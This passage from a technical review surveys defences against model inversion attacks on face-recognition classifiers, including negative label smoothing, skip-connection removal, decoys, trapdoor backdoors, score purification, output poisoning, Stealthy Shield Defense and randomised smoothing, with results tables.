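Together, the experiments refute the claim that these defences work by reducing dependence on the inputs, at least when dependence is measured by HSIC, by memorisation or by the share of pixels used in training. They do not refute a looser version of the claim. An attacker can only recover what the model has encoded about a person's appearance, and a defence that lowers attack accuracy may well have changed what is encoded. Torp and colleagues allow for this possibility in their discussion of TL-DMI. Ho and colleagues never claimed that the private information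 kept out of the early layers consisted of memorised photographs, and it may have been a particular kind of feature.

Torp and colleagues found that MID lowered PPA's attack accuracy on ResNet-152 by 49 points and test accuracy by less than one point. TL-DMI lowered attack accuracy by 69 points and test accuracy by just under five. The researchers propose that the defended models rely more on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but are invisible to people and easily disturbed.

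## Training the model to mislead the attacker's search

A defence may lower attack accuracy because the model holds less private information, or because the attacker's search fails to find what the model still holds. Torp and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on the first explanation for several defences. Other researchers have deliberately tried to mislead the search.

These defences accept that a useful classifier has to hold identifying information. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the generator-based attack in 2019, argued that a highly predictive model links features strongly to labels, and that attackers exploit this link. Liu and Chen apply the argument to faces in *Trap-MID* (2024), arguing that a model must learn features such as hairstyle and facial proportions to tell one person from everyone else. If the defender can't remove that information without ruining the model, they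 can instead try to make the attacker's search end on the wrong face. The attacker looks for images with high scores, so the defender trains the model to give high scores to images that don't resemble the target person.

### Negative label smoothing

The simplest of these defences changes only the training labels. For a photograph of the first of three people, the usual label is (1, 0, 0), and training pushes the model's probabilities towards it. Label smoothing, a common way to make classifiers less overconfident, mixes this label with a uniform one. For $C$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the new label is

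$$y^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C}.$$

Label smoothing with a factor of $\alpha = 0.3$ changes the label (1, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that smoothing with a positive factor makes a model easier to invert, and proposed a negative factor as a defence. With $\alpha = -0.3$, the label becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). These numbers can't be probabilities, but the loss function still works with them and penalises any confidence in the wrong classes.

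Label smoothing affects confidence through the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit, which is $p_j - y_j^{\text{LS}}$, where $p_j$ is the model's probability for that class and $y_j^{\text{LS}}$ is its smoothed label. Training raises the correct class's logit as long as its probability is below the label. With a hard label of 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the label is 0.91, so training lowers the logit when the probability exceeds 0.91. A negative $\alpha$ puts the label above 1, which no probability can reach, so training keeps raising the logit and the model becomes overconfident.

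Struppek and colleagues illustrated the consequences with points on a plane, divided into three classes. A simulated attack started at a point in one class and moved until the model was 95% confident that it belonged to another. Against a model trained with hard labels, this took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest real example. With positive smoothing it took 3,113 steps but ended only 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing the attack reached the 95% threshold after 53 steps, just across the decision boundary and far from any real data. It stayed near the boundary even when run for 5,000 steps.

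They then trained ResNet-152 face classifiers and attacked them with PPA:

| Smoothing factor | FaceScrub test accuracy | FaceScrub attack accuracy | CelebA test accuracy | CelebA attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| 0 (hard labels) | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

Struppek and colleagues also measured how much an attacker learns about the people from the reconstructions, by training a new classifier on the reconstructed faces alone and testing it on the real FaceScrub photographs. The classifier recognised 61.2% of the photographs when the reconstructions came from the undefended model and 16.5% when they came from the model trained with negative smoothing. However, how well the defence works depends on the architecture. On a DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, the same smoothing factor lowered attack accuracy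 only from 76.49% to 72.70%.

The researchers examined the attack's stages separately to find where it fails. The defended model led the attack to choose worse starting faces than an undefended one, but the final selection was hardly affected. Most of the damage occurred during optimisation. The gradient points in much the same direction from one step to the next when the model is undefended, but with the defended model it kept changing direction, and later steps were often at right angles to the previous step or even opposed to it. This also happened when the researchers replaced PPA's loss with cross-entropy, so the instability is not specific to that loss.

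### Weakening late skip connections

Most modern image networks have skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. If the block's own computation is $g_i$, its output is $z_{i+1} = z_i + g_i(z_i)$. Designers use skip connections because they help gradients travel back through very deep networks during training. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, suspected that they help an attacker's gradients too. Let $v_i$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $z_i$, and $J_i$ the derivative of $g_i$ with respect to its input. During an attack, the gradient passes back through the block as

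$$v_i = v_{i+1} + v_{i+1}J_i.$$

The first term comes from the skip connection and is the same whatever the block computes. Without the connection, only the second term remains.

Koh and colleagues tested this on networks with four stages of blocks. They removed the skip connections from one stage at a time, trained each altered network in the usual way and compared networks with similar test accuracy. They left the third stage alone because removing its connections severely reduced test accuracy. Removing them from the last stage usually hurt the attack most, although in one comparison on ResNet-34 the second stage mattered more. They think the last stage usually matters most because the gradient passes through it first on its way back, so any damage there affects all the earlier stages.

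They call the defence RoLSS, for removal of last-stage skip connections. Two milder versions recover some of the lost test accuracy. One keeps the connection but multiplies its signal by a small factor $k$, so that $z_{i+1} = g_i(z_i) + k z_i$, with $k = 0.2$ for ResNets. The other trains with the connections in place for five epochs (passes through the training data) and without them for the remaining 95. These are the results for ResNet-101 on FaceScrub, under PPA:

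| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.86% | 83.00% |
| BiDO | 90.31% | 67.07% |
| RoLSS | 92.40% | 58.68% |
| Scaled connections | 93.79% | 71.06% |
| Two-stage training | 94.16% | 77.26% |

RoLSS beats BiDO on both measures here. On ResNet-50, however, BiDO protected better, with an attack accuracy of 58.41% compared with 68.44% for RoLSS, but had lower test accuracy. RoLSS reduces test accuracy much more on DenseNets, whose skip connections append earlier features to later ones instead of adding them. On DenseNet-169, it cut attack accuracy from 77.15% to 6.77%, but test accuracy fell from 94.28% to 72.14%. Scaling the connections brought test accuracy back up to 92.95%, but attack accuracy rose to 60.99%.

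On ResNet-101, the search reached probabilities close to 1 with or without the last-stage connections, so the attack's failure is not explained by gradients too weak to raise the score. Without the connections, many of the high-scoring faces didn't look like the target person. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern with TL-DMI.

The defender also has to remove the skip connections before training finishes. RepVGG, a technique for speeding up networks, trains with skip connections and then merges them into ordinary layers. The merged network computes the same function, so an attacker gets the same gradients. Koh and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 85.19% on one such network before merging and 86.13% afterwards. The protection must therefore come from what the network learns while training without the connections.

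### Decoy samples

Another approach gives the attacker's search a specific wrong answer to find. *NetGuard* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds fake images from a generative adversarial network to the training process. According to Liu and Chen, the defender first trains an extra classifier on public data, then runs model inversion attacks on it and the target model. The attack on the target model produces imitations of the protected person, and the attack on the extra classifier produces imitations of someone in the public data. The defender then fine-tunes the target model to reject the first set and accept the second as the protected person. An attacker who searches for the protected person should now find the other person's face. *NetGuard* also uses continual learning, a group of techniques for updating a model without erasing what it has already learned, to preserve accuracy.

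Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Defense*, put the decoys in the dataset. The defender takes images from an unrelated class, labels them as the protected person, and randomly mislabels a small fraction of the private images. Training then makes the loss flat around the decoys and steep around the real photographs, so the attacker's search is more likely to settle among the decoys. Chen and colleagues emphasise that this lets each individual control the privacy risk of their own data.

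Both methods need extra data and protect few people at once. NetGuard protects a single class, and Data-Centric Defense roughly quadruples the number of images in each class it protects. Liu and Chen also point out that using real faces as decoys may cause a face-recognition system to confidently identify an uninvolved member of the public as the protected person.

### Trapdoors

Liu and Chen's own defence, Trap-MID, protects every class at once and needs no extra data. It adapts the backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden pattern called a trigger. In Trap-MID, the defender plants one trigger for each person in the training set. The model learns to label any face with person 12's trigger "person 12", whoever the face shows. An attacker searching for person 12 can then reach a high score by adding the trigger to an arbitrary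 face, which is easier than working out what person 12 looks like.

Training minimises the sum of an ordinary classification loss and a trapdoor loss:

$$\min_\theta\; (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[\mathcal L(f_\theta(T(X)),Y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{Y'}\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal L(f_\theta(T(\Pi_{Y'}(X))),Y')\big].$$

The first term trains the model to recognise people. For the second, the defender picks a random label $Y'$ for each photograph, adds that label's trigger with the function $\Pi_{Y'}$, and trains the model to output $Y'$. The weight $\beta$, usually 0.2, sets the importance of the trapdoors. The transformation $T$ randomly crops, flips or rotates the image so that the trapdoor still works when an attacker does the same.

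A trigger $k_y$ is a full-size image that the defender blends faintly into the photograph:

$$\Pi_y(X) = (1-b)X + b\,k_y.$$

At the usual blend ratio of $b = 0.02$, no pixel changes by more than 2% of the brightness range, or about five steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The triggers start out as random noise. A discriminator learns to tell triggered photographs from clean ones, and training adjusts the triggers to fool it while still producing the right labels:

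$$\min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_Y\mathbb{E}_X\big[-\log D(\Pi_Y(X)) + \mathcal L(f_\theta(T(\Pi_Y(X))),Y)\big].$$

The defender's discriminator matters because many attacks use their own to penalise images that look unnatural. PLG-MI, for example, trains a generator to produce a separate set of faces for each target class, using the target model's labels for public images. Without the defender's discriminator, PLG-MI's attack accuracy against Trap-MID was 89.44%. With it, accuracy depended on the blend ratio, falling from 93.86% at a ratio of 0.05 to 1.92% at 0.03.

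Liu and Chen support the design with a theorem about two quantities. The first, $\delta$, is how much more strongly the model associates a class with triggered images than with genuine photographs of that class, measured in average log-probability. The second, $\epsilon$, is an upper limit on how far the distribution of triggered images is from that of ordinary ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem states that

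$$\mathbb{E}_Y\mathbb{E}_X\big[\log p_f(\Pi_Y(X)\mid Y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[\log p_f(X\mid Y)\big] + (\delta-\epsilon).$$

Here $p_f(x \mid y)$ measures how plausible an image is as an example of class $y$, based on the model's prediction and how natural the image looks. If the trapdoor is effective and natural enough for $\delta$ to exceed $\epsilon$, triggered images are on average more plausible than real photographs of the person.

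The theorem does not guarantee that the trapdoors will mislead an attack, as Liu and Chen acknowledge. It compares averages, while an attack searches for individual images with high scores, and the images it finds depend on where the search starts and how it moves. An attacker who knows about the trapdoors can also change the objective to avoid them, and Liu and Chen found that such adaptive attacks do far better.

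Their main experiment used VGG16 classifiers trained on 1,000 CelebA identities. They trained each defence five times and averaged the results. The columns after test accuracy give attack accuracy under GMI (the 2019 attack), KEDMI, PLG-MI, and LOMMA (Nguyen and colleagues' method, here combined with KEDMI).

| Defence | Test accuracy | GMI | KEDMI | PLG-MI | LOMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.21% | 14.29% | 56.46% | 95.81% | 79.47% |
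| MID | 77.89% | 9.88% | 53.24% | 92.72% | 67.72% |
| BiDO | 78.97% | 4.92% | 34.84% | 89.18% | 63.56% |
| Negative label smoothing | 81.99% | 7.80% | 32.45% | 89.38% | 77.67% |
| Trap-MID | 81.37% | 0.24% | 9.24% | 6.23% | 61.25% |

PLG-MI nearly always succeeded against the older defences, but Trap-MID reduced the attack's accuracy from 95.81% to 6.23%, while the model's test accuracy fell from 86.21% to 81.37%. Liu and Chen attribute the failure of negative smoothing to PLG-MI's loss, which uses the logits directly and so doesn't flatten out when the model is very confident.

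Two further measurements suggest that Trap-MID works as intended. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% found trigger features in 78.68% of PLG-MI's reconstructions. The second measurement was the share of faces from PLG-MI's generator that were closer to the public photographs than to the private ones. This share was 23.39% against an undefended model and 70.33% against Trap-MID, almost as high as the 73.50% for a generator that had never had contact with the target model.

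Trap-MID is much less effective against LOMMA. LOMMA's extra models learn to imitate the target on public images, and because those images contain no triggers, the extra models learn the trapdoors poorly. Results also vary between training runs because the triggers start out random. In the worst of the five runs, PLG-MI reached 15.72%.

The defence also needs tuning for high-resolution models. With the defence's default settings, PPA had an attack accuracy of 65.93% against a ResNet-152, compared with 80.61% against an undefended model. Liu and Chen reduced this to 0.25% by raising the trapdoor weight and choosing a fainter blend. The tuned model's test accuracy was 83.82%, compared with 86.78% for the undefended model.

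A trapdoor is also a security risk. The defender trains the model until triggers work more than 99% of the time. Anyone who obtained the triggers and could alter an image before it reached the model could therefore pass as any person in the training set. Liu and Chen instead stress that their trigger detector also caught over 78% of adversarial examples, images altered to cause a wrong prediction.

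### False certainty and premature saturation

Trap-MID misleads the search by design, but some defences with other aims may have a similar effect. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the 2019 attack) measured out-of-distribution confidence, which is how confidently a model assigns one of its known classes to an input that belongs to none of them. For a face classifier, they showed the model photographs of people outside its training set and averaged the highest probability it gave to anyone. These are their results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, under PPA:

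| Defence | Test accuracy | Out-of-distribution confidence | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.39% | 0.42 | 85.93% |
| BiDO | 92.54% | 0.60 | 49.40% |
| MIDRE | 90.60% | 0.88 | 23.33% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 0.90 | 16.00% |
| BiDO+ | 93.21% | 0.22 | 52.39% |
| TL-DMI | 91.71% | 0.48 | 25.89% |
| Low-rank feature filtering | 94.79% | 0.54 | 25.07% |
| Trap-MID | 93.10% | 0.35 | 70.39% |

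BiDO, MIDRE and negative label smoothing all make the model much more confident when it classifies people who weren't in its training data, which Zhang and colleagues call false certainty. They trained each defence at eight settings with similar test accuracy. Within each defence, attack accuracy tended to be lower at settings where this confidence was higher, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

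False certainty can disrupt an attack because the generator's first faces also belong to strangers. An undefended model is confident only near the target person's real face, so rising confidence indicates that the search is getting closer. A model with false certainty is highly confident across large areas of the generator's latent space, including areas that produce other people's faces. The search enters one of these areas early, when the generated face still looks nothing like the target. Because confidence is already close to its maximum, the gradient shrinks and the face barely improves after that. Zhang and colleagues call this premature saturation.

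This account is compatible with the erratic gradients that Struppek and colleagues observed. Where the confidence surface is nearly flat, the little slope that remains may not point in a consistent direction.

To test whether confidence affects the attack, Zhang and colleagues changed the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. For example, a two-class model with logits of 4 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 0.98. At $T = 4$ the logits become 1 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.73. The first class still has the higher probability, so temperature scaling changes the model's confidence without changing its predictions or test accuracy.

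Softening a defended model made it easier to attack. As $T$ rose from 4 to 35, out-of-distribution confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose to 84%. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 24% in the introduction but 29% in the section on the experiment. Sharpening an undefended model raised out-of-distribution confidence from 0.38 to 0.94 and reduced attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

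The test shows that much of the apparent protection can disappear without any change in what the model has learned about faces. False certainty doesn't fully explain the protection, though, because the softened model was slightly less confident about strangers than the undefended model but still a little harder to attack.

It is less clear that temperature acts by flattening the search's path. PPA's usual loss first divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which cancels any temperature. If Zhang and colleagues used that loss here, as they did by default, temperature could have affected only the stages where PPA selects faces by confidence score.

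### Confident matches for strangers

False certainty makes a face-recognition system less safe to use. Struppek and colleagues give the example of a high-security building that uses face recognition to control access. Most people who might walk up to the door are not enrolled, and the classifier has no "none of these" answer. The system must therefore reject anyone whose best match falls below a confidence threshold. If the model is nearly certain that a stranger is an enrolled employee, the system lets the stranger in. In a police watchlist system, the same error would flag an innocent person as a suspect.

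To measure the risk, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of photographs of enrolled people. At that threshold, the undefended model would accept about 194 of 1,000 photographs of strangers. The number rises to 230 with BiDO, 278 with MIDRE and 976 with negative label smoothing.

The last figure depends heavily on the threshold. The chance that an enrolled person's photograph scores higher than a stranger's was 93.68% with negative smoothing, about the same as the 93.38% without a defence. The model therefore still ranks most strangers below enrolled people, even though it is very confident about both. Given these two figures, a stricter threshold could reject 80% of strangers and still accept at least 87% of photographs of enrolled people. However, the operator would have to know to set it extremely close to 1, and it would lock out more employees.

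Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks*, try to correct the problem in BiDO. Their version, BiDO+, adds images from outside the model's classes to training so that the model learns to treat them as unknown. They report that BiDO+ reduced the acceptance of such images at the 95% threshold by 55.02% compared with BiDO, with comparable test accuracy.

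In Zhang and colleagues' FaceScrub test, BiDO+ lowered out-of-distribution confidence from BiDO's 0.60 to 0.22, while attack accuracy rose only from 49.40% to 52.39%. Most of BiDO's protection there must therefore come from something other than high out-of-distribution confidence, even though its confidence and its resistance to attack are strongly correlated. BiDO+ weakened protection more on CelebA, where attack accuracy rose from 19.20% to 36.21%, although test accuracy also improved by four points. BiDO+ needs suitable extra images, and its protection on FaceScrub is still much weaker than that of MIDRE or negative smoothing.

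Other defences resist inversion without making the model so confident about strangers. On FaceScrub, TL-DMI reduced attack accuracy by 60 points but raised out-of-distribution confidence only from 0.42 to 0.48. Low-rank feature filtering gave similar protection with a confidence of 0.54, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs, lowered both attack accuracy and confidence. Trap-MID also kept confidence low on FaceScrub, at 0.35, but it protected poorly in this test with the settings from the original paper. Its trapdoors affect only images that contain a trigger, so they should not make the model more confident about ordinary photographs of strangers.

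## Leaving the model unchanged and altering what it releases

All the defences discussed so far change how the target model is trained, so they don't help an owner who can't retrain it. In *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the survey, argue that retraining is impractical for large, well-established models. They propose an output-side defence, which leaves the parameters unchanged and alters what the model returns to a query. A black-box attacker learns about the training data only from these outputs, so altering them can limit what leaks.

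Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, give two more reasons to alter a model's outputs rather than retrain it. Large models now mostly run on servers, where outsiders can only send queries. Retraining also does little to stop some black-box attacks. In their test on a FaceScrub classifier, a label-only attack called LOKT reached 90.2% attack accuracy without a defence and 91.6% with the retraining defence TL-DMI.

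### Rounding, hiding and random noise

The simplest output-side defence is to round the scores, which Fredrikson and colleagues suggested in 2015. Rounding to one decimal place turns scores of (0.62, 0.31, 0.07) into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Users lose the fine differences between classes but nearly always get the same top answer. With a thousand classes, all but the largest few scores round to zero. The result closely resembles the truncated vectors on which Yang, Chang and Liang trained their inversion network in 2019, so rounding probably makes the reconstructed faces more generic without stopping the attack.

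A provider can go further and return only the predicted label. Users then lose the confidence score, which a face-recognition door needs to reject strangers. The protection is also weaker than it seems. Against the undefended FaceScrub classifier, Zhuang and colleagues measured 55.2% attack accuracy for Mirror, an attack that reads the scores and evolves latent codes with a genetic algorithm. LOKT was much more accurate with labels alone. It uses them to train substitutes for the target model, then runs a white-box attack on the substitutes.

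Zhou and colleagues point out that adding random noise to the scores blurs all the information in them, whether or not an attacker could use it, and so reduces accuracy more than necessary. Wang and colleagues had made a similar criticism of noise-based defences when they introduced MID. If the noise is drawn afresh for each answer, an attacker can also reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Noise with standard deviation $s$ falls to $s/\sqrt m$ when $m$ answers are averaged, so a hundred repetitions reduce it tenfold.

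A provider that returns only labels can randomise those instead. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, tested this against BREP-MI, a label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues. When the provider released the model's own label 96% of the time and a random other label otherwise, accuracy fell from 100% to 95.0%. The attack succeeded for 77% of the targets, compared with 73% without the noise. BREP-MI averages over many probes at each step, which probably explains why a few wrong labels did not weaken the attack.

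### Purifying the scores

An inversion network can reconstruct a particular photograph because different photographs of the same person get slightly different scores. In *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020) try to remove these differences by passing the scores through a second network, the purifier, before releasing them. The purifier is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and it learns from photographs outside the target model's training set.

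If $f(x)$ is the score vector for a photograph $x$ and $P$ is the purifier, its training loss is

$$\lVert P(f(x))-f(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(P(f(x)),\hat y\big)-\lambda_2\,\lVert M(P(f(x)))-x\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term keeps the purified scores close to the originals. The second is a cross-entropy loss that preserves the predicted label $\hat y$. The third lowers the purifier's loss when $M$, an inversion network that the defender trains at the same time, fails to recover the photograph from the purified scores. The defender discards $M$ after training. Purification raised the attacker's reconstruction error up to fourfold, while the classifier lost less than 0.4% of its accuracy.

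*Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a later version, is mainly a defence against membership inference. It adds random noise to the compressed scores and rebuilds them to look typical of the predicted class. It also swaps the top two labels for some training photographs, so the model is no more accurate on its training data than on new data. On a FaceScrub classifier, it raised the mean squared error of inversion attack reconstructions from 0.0114 to 0.0454.

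Both papers measure how well an attacker can reconstruct the photograph behind a particular query. Neither aims to stop an attacker from learning what a person in the training set generally looks like, and Yang and colleagues exclude attacks that infer information about a class. Zhuang and colleagues later ran such attacks against Purifier on a CelebA classifier. Purifier reduced Mirror's attack accuracy from 18.0% to 3.6%, but BREP-MI's only from 26.8% to 22.8% and LOKT's from 50.2% to 40.2%. Test accuracy fell from 92.1% to 84.5%, a much larger loss than the original paper reports. Zhuang and colleagues had to choose some of the settings, so a better-tuned version might lose less accuracy.

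### Poisoning the attacker's training data

Some defenders add noise designed to hinder the attacker. In a 2021 method by Wen and colleagues, the defender trains an inversion network, then adjusts each score vector to maximise that network's error without changing the top label. The noise is tailored to that network, but a real attacker trains a new one on the noisy scores after the defence is in place, and it can learn to compensate for the noise. When Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, it reduced attack accuracy from 94.80% to 82.54%.

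Zhou and colleagues target the attacker's training instead. Because an inversion network learns from the target model's own answers, the defender can poison its training data, altering the scores so that the network learns the wrong lesson. If $T$ is the target model, $I$ the inversion network, $R$ the reconstruction error and $\delta_x$ the change to the scores for image $x$, the defender wants

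$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb E_{x\in D_{\text{private}}}\big[R(I^*(T(x)),x)\big],\qquad I^*=\arg\min_I\;\mathbb E_{x\in D_{\text{attack}}}\big[R(I(T(x)+\delta_x),x)\big].$$

The problem has two levels. The attacker (right) trains the best network they can on the altered scores, and the defender (left) picks the alterations that make this network worst at reconstructing the private photographs. The set $\Delta$ contains only changes that keep the same class ranked first, so the model's predictions and accuracy should stay the same.

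Solving this exactly would mean training a new inversion network after every small adjustment. Zhou and colleagues use a shortcut from Witches' Brew, a published method for poisoning training data. The defender trains one substitute inversion network on unaltered scores, keeps it fixed and computes two gradients with respect to its parameters. One, $g_\delta$, is the gradient of the attacker's training loss on the altered scores. The other, $g_{\text{def}}$, is the gradient of the defender's loss, which is the reconstruction error on the private photographs with a minus sign. The defender then adjusts the scores step by step to minimise

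$$1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{def}},\,g_\delta\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{def}}\rVert\,\lVert g_\delta\rVert}.$$

This quantity is zero when the gradients point in the same direction. In that case, each training step that helps the attacker fit the altered scores also makes the network worse at reconstructing private photographs.

Zhou and colleagues call this defence LPA. They also tried LFP, which changes only a small share of the answers but may change their labels. In the main test, the target model recognised 100 people from FaceScrub, and the attacker trained an inversion network on photographs of 100 other people. Distortion is roughly the Euclidean distance between the original and released scores.

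| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Reconstruction error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.82% | 32.32% | 0.2076 | – |
| MID | 93.94% | 25.64% | 0.2274 | 0.1146 |
| LFP | 90.57% | 30.28% | 0.2140 | 0.0604 |
| LPA | 94.82% | 5.08% | 0.2318 | 0.0034 |

LPA greatly reduced attack accuracy with a tiny change to the scores and no loss of test accuracy. LFP failed, probably because the attacker still had plenty of clean examples to learn from. LPA worked less well on other data, reducing attack accuracy only from 94.80% to 74.72% on handwritten digits and from 46.10% to 38.64% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

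The protection also depends on how well the defender guesses the attacker's network. In the main test, the substitute and the attacker's network both had five convolutional blocks. Against an attacker with six blocks, LPA lowered attack accuracy from 33.67% to 20.46%, which is still four times the accuracy of the five-block attacker under LPA. Larger changes to the scores protect better, up to a point. When Zhou and colleagues raised the size of the change to 1.0, test accuracy fell to 56.35%, so their procedure evidently doesn't always preserve the model's top-ranked class.

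LPA never changes the top label. This is its main selling point but also its biggest weakness, because a label-only attacker gets exactly the same answers as before. Label-only attacks such as BREP-MI and LOKT would therefore work just as well against a model with LPA as against an undefended one. Zhou and colleagues tested only attackers who train on full score vectors. To stop label-only attacks, an output-side defence has to change the label for some queries, preferably the attacker's and not the users'.

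### Stealthy Shield Defense

Stealthy Shield Defense (SSD) does change labels, mostly when the model is unsure. It is the newest output-side method in the list of image defences by Fang and colleagues, whose survey runs to April 2026. Zhuang and colleagues start from the observation that inversion attacks go after one person at a time. They therefore want the model's answers to differ as little as possible between photographs of the same person. The measure they use is conditional mutual information, $I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)$, which is how much the prediction $\hat Y$ reveals about the image $X$ to someone who already knows the true label $Y$. They prove that

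$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)=I(X;\hat Y)-I(\hat Y;Y).$$

MID is designed to reduce $I(X;\hat Y)$, which can make predictions less accurate. A defender can reduce the conditional version either by making predictions depend less on the image or by making them match the true labels more closely.

SSD works on one answer at a time. It starts with the model's scores $f(x)$ and draws a class $y$ at random, favouring classes with high scores. It then looks up $q_y$, the average score vector for validation photographs of that class, and moves the answer towards it by solving

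$$\min_p\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert p-f(x)\rVert_1\le\varepsilon\,H(f(x)).$$

Here $p$ is the released score vector, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the defence, and $H$ is the entropy of the original scores, which is high when the model's confidence is low.

The entropy limit lets SSD change uncertain answers more than confident ones. Suppose the model gives one person 0.98 and another 0.02. The entropy is about 0.1, so at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the scores can change by no more than 0.05 in total. If the model instead spreads its scores evenly over 530 people, the limit is above 3. Two score vectors cannot differ by more than 2, so SSD can replace the whole answer with the average for a randomly drawn person. A clear photograph of someone in the training set usually gets a confident answer, but an attacker's early guesses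 often don't, so the attacker gets most of the misleading labels.

Zhuang and colleagues tuned the retraining-based defences to similar accuracy and compared them with SSD on a FaceScrub classifier. C2FMI is another attack that uses a genetic algorithm. The last four columns give attack accuracy.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Mirror (scores) | C2FMI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) | LOKT (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
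| None | 98.2% | 55.2% | 19.6% | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| MID | 95.5% | 38.0% | 0.2% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| BiDO | 95.3% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 33.6% | 82.2% |
| Negative label smoothing | 95.6% | 45.8% | 13.6% | 36.0% | 84.8% |
| TL-DMI | 95.8% | 39.2% | 7.0% | 30.4% | 91.6% |
| SSD | 97.0% | 32.2% | 1.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

SSD has the highest test accuracy of the defences and by far the lowest attack accuracy under both label-only attacks. Its advantage is smaller when the attacker can see the scores. BiDO does almost as well against Mirror, and MID does better against C2FMI. On the CelebA classifier from the Purifier comparison, SSD reduced LOKT's attack accuracy from 50.2% to 1.2%, but it also reduced test accuracy from 92.1% to 87.1%.

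Most of these tests used images of 64 by 64 pixels. In a test with images of 224 by 224, SSD lowered Mirror's accuracy from 32% to 17%, but that test covered only 20 people, with five reconstructions each.

### Robust Privacy

SSD is practical but gives no formal guarantee for individual queries. Jin and colleagues offer one, called Robust Privacy, which they adapt from research on adversarial examples. In that research, a certificate guarantees that small changes to an image can't alter the label a classifier gives it. If every image near $x$ gets the same label as $x$, an attacker can't tell from the label which of those images someone submitted.

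An input $x$ has $(R,\alpha)$-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model gives the same label to every input within distance $R$ of it. Imagine that an attacker picks a neighbour $x'$ of $x$. Someone tosses a coin, submits one of the two and shows the attacker the label. If both inputs have the same label, the attacker can only guess and is right half the time. If the labels differ, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$, the attacker might always be right. The overall chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

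$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac12+\alpha=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

An ordinary neural network doesn't come with such a guarantee, but randomised smoothing can provide one without retraining. The provider makes $N$ copies of the submitted image, adds different random noise to each, runs the unchanged model on all of them and returns the most common label. This approximates the smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\Pr\big[h(x+\xi)=c\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

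where $h$ is the original model and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the top class wins at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class wins more than $p_B$. An existing theorem then guarantees the same answer within the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The provider estimates the two shares from the $N$ votes, and $\alpha$ covers the chance that the estimates are wrong.

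Jin and colleagues first tried this on medical insurance records. The model labelled people as high-risk or not, and the attacker knew everything about a person except their age. The attacker varied the age until the label changed, which left a range of possible ages. The median range was 23.5 years wide for the unprotected model. It rose to 27.7 years with $\sigma=0.6$, at 92.86% accuracy, and to 30.0 years with $\sigma=1.0$, at 84.21% accuracy.

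The second experiment was a model inversion attack. Jin and colleagues ran BREP-MI with its recommended settings against a face classifier for 1,000 CelebA identities, 100 of which were targets. If the labels around a face stay the same, BREP-MI's probes reveal no direction. These are the results with 100 noisy copies per query:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
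| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At $\sigma=0.10$, attack success fell to 4%, with a greater loss of accuracy. Differentially private training reduced accuracy much more, to 61.7%, and attack success was 17%.

Smoothing could reduce accuracy more on harder photographs than it did in Jin and colleagues' test. They used 1,000 photographs, one for each identity, and the unprotected model identified all of them correctly. In the other studies, undefended CelebA classifiers recognise between about 85% and 96% of new photographs. The 1,000 photographs may have been unusually easy or part of the training data.

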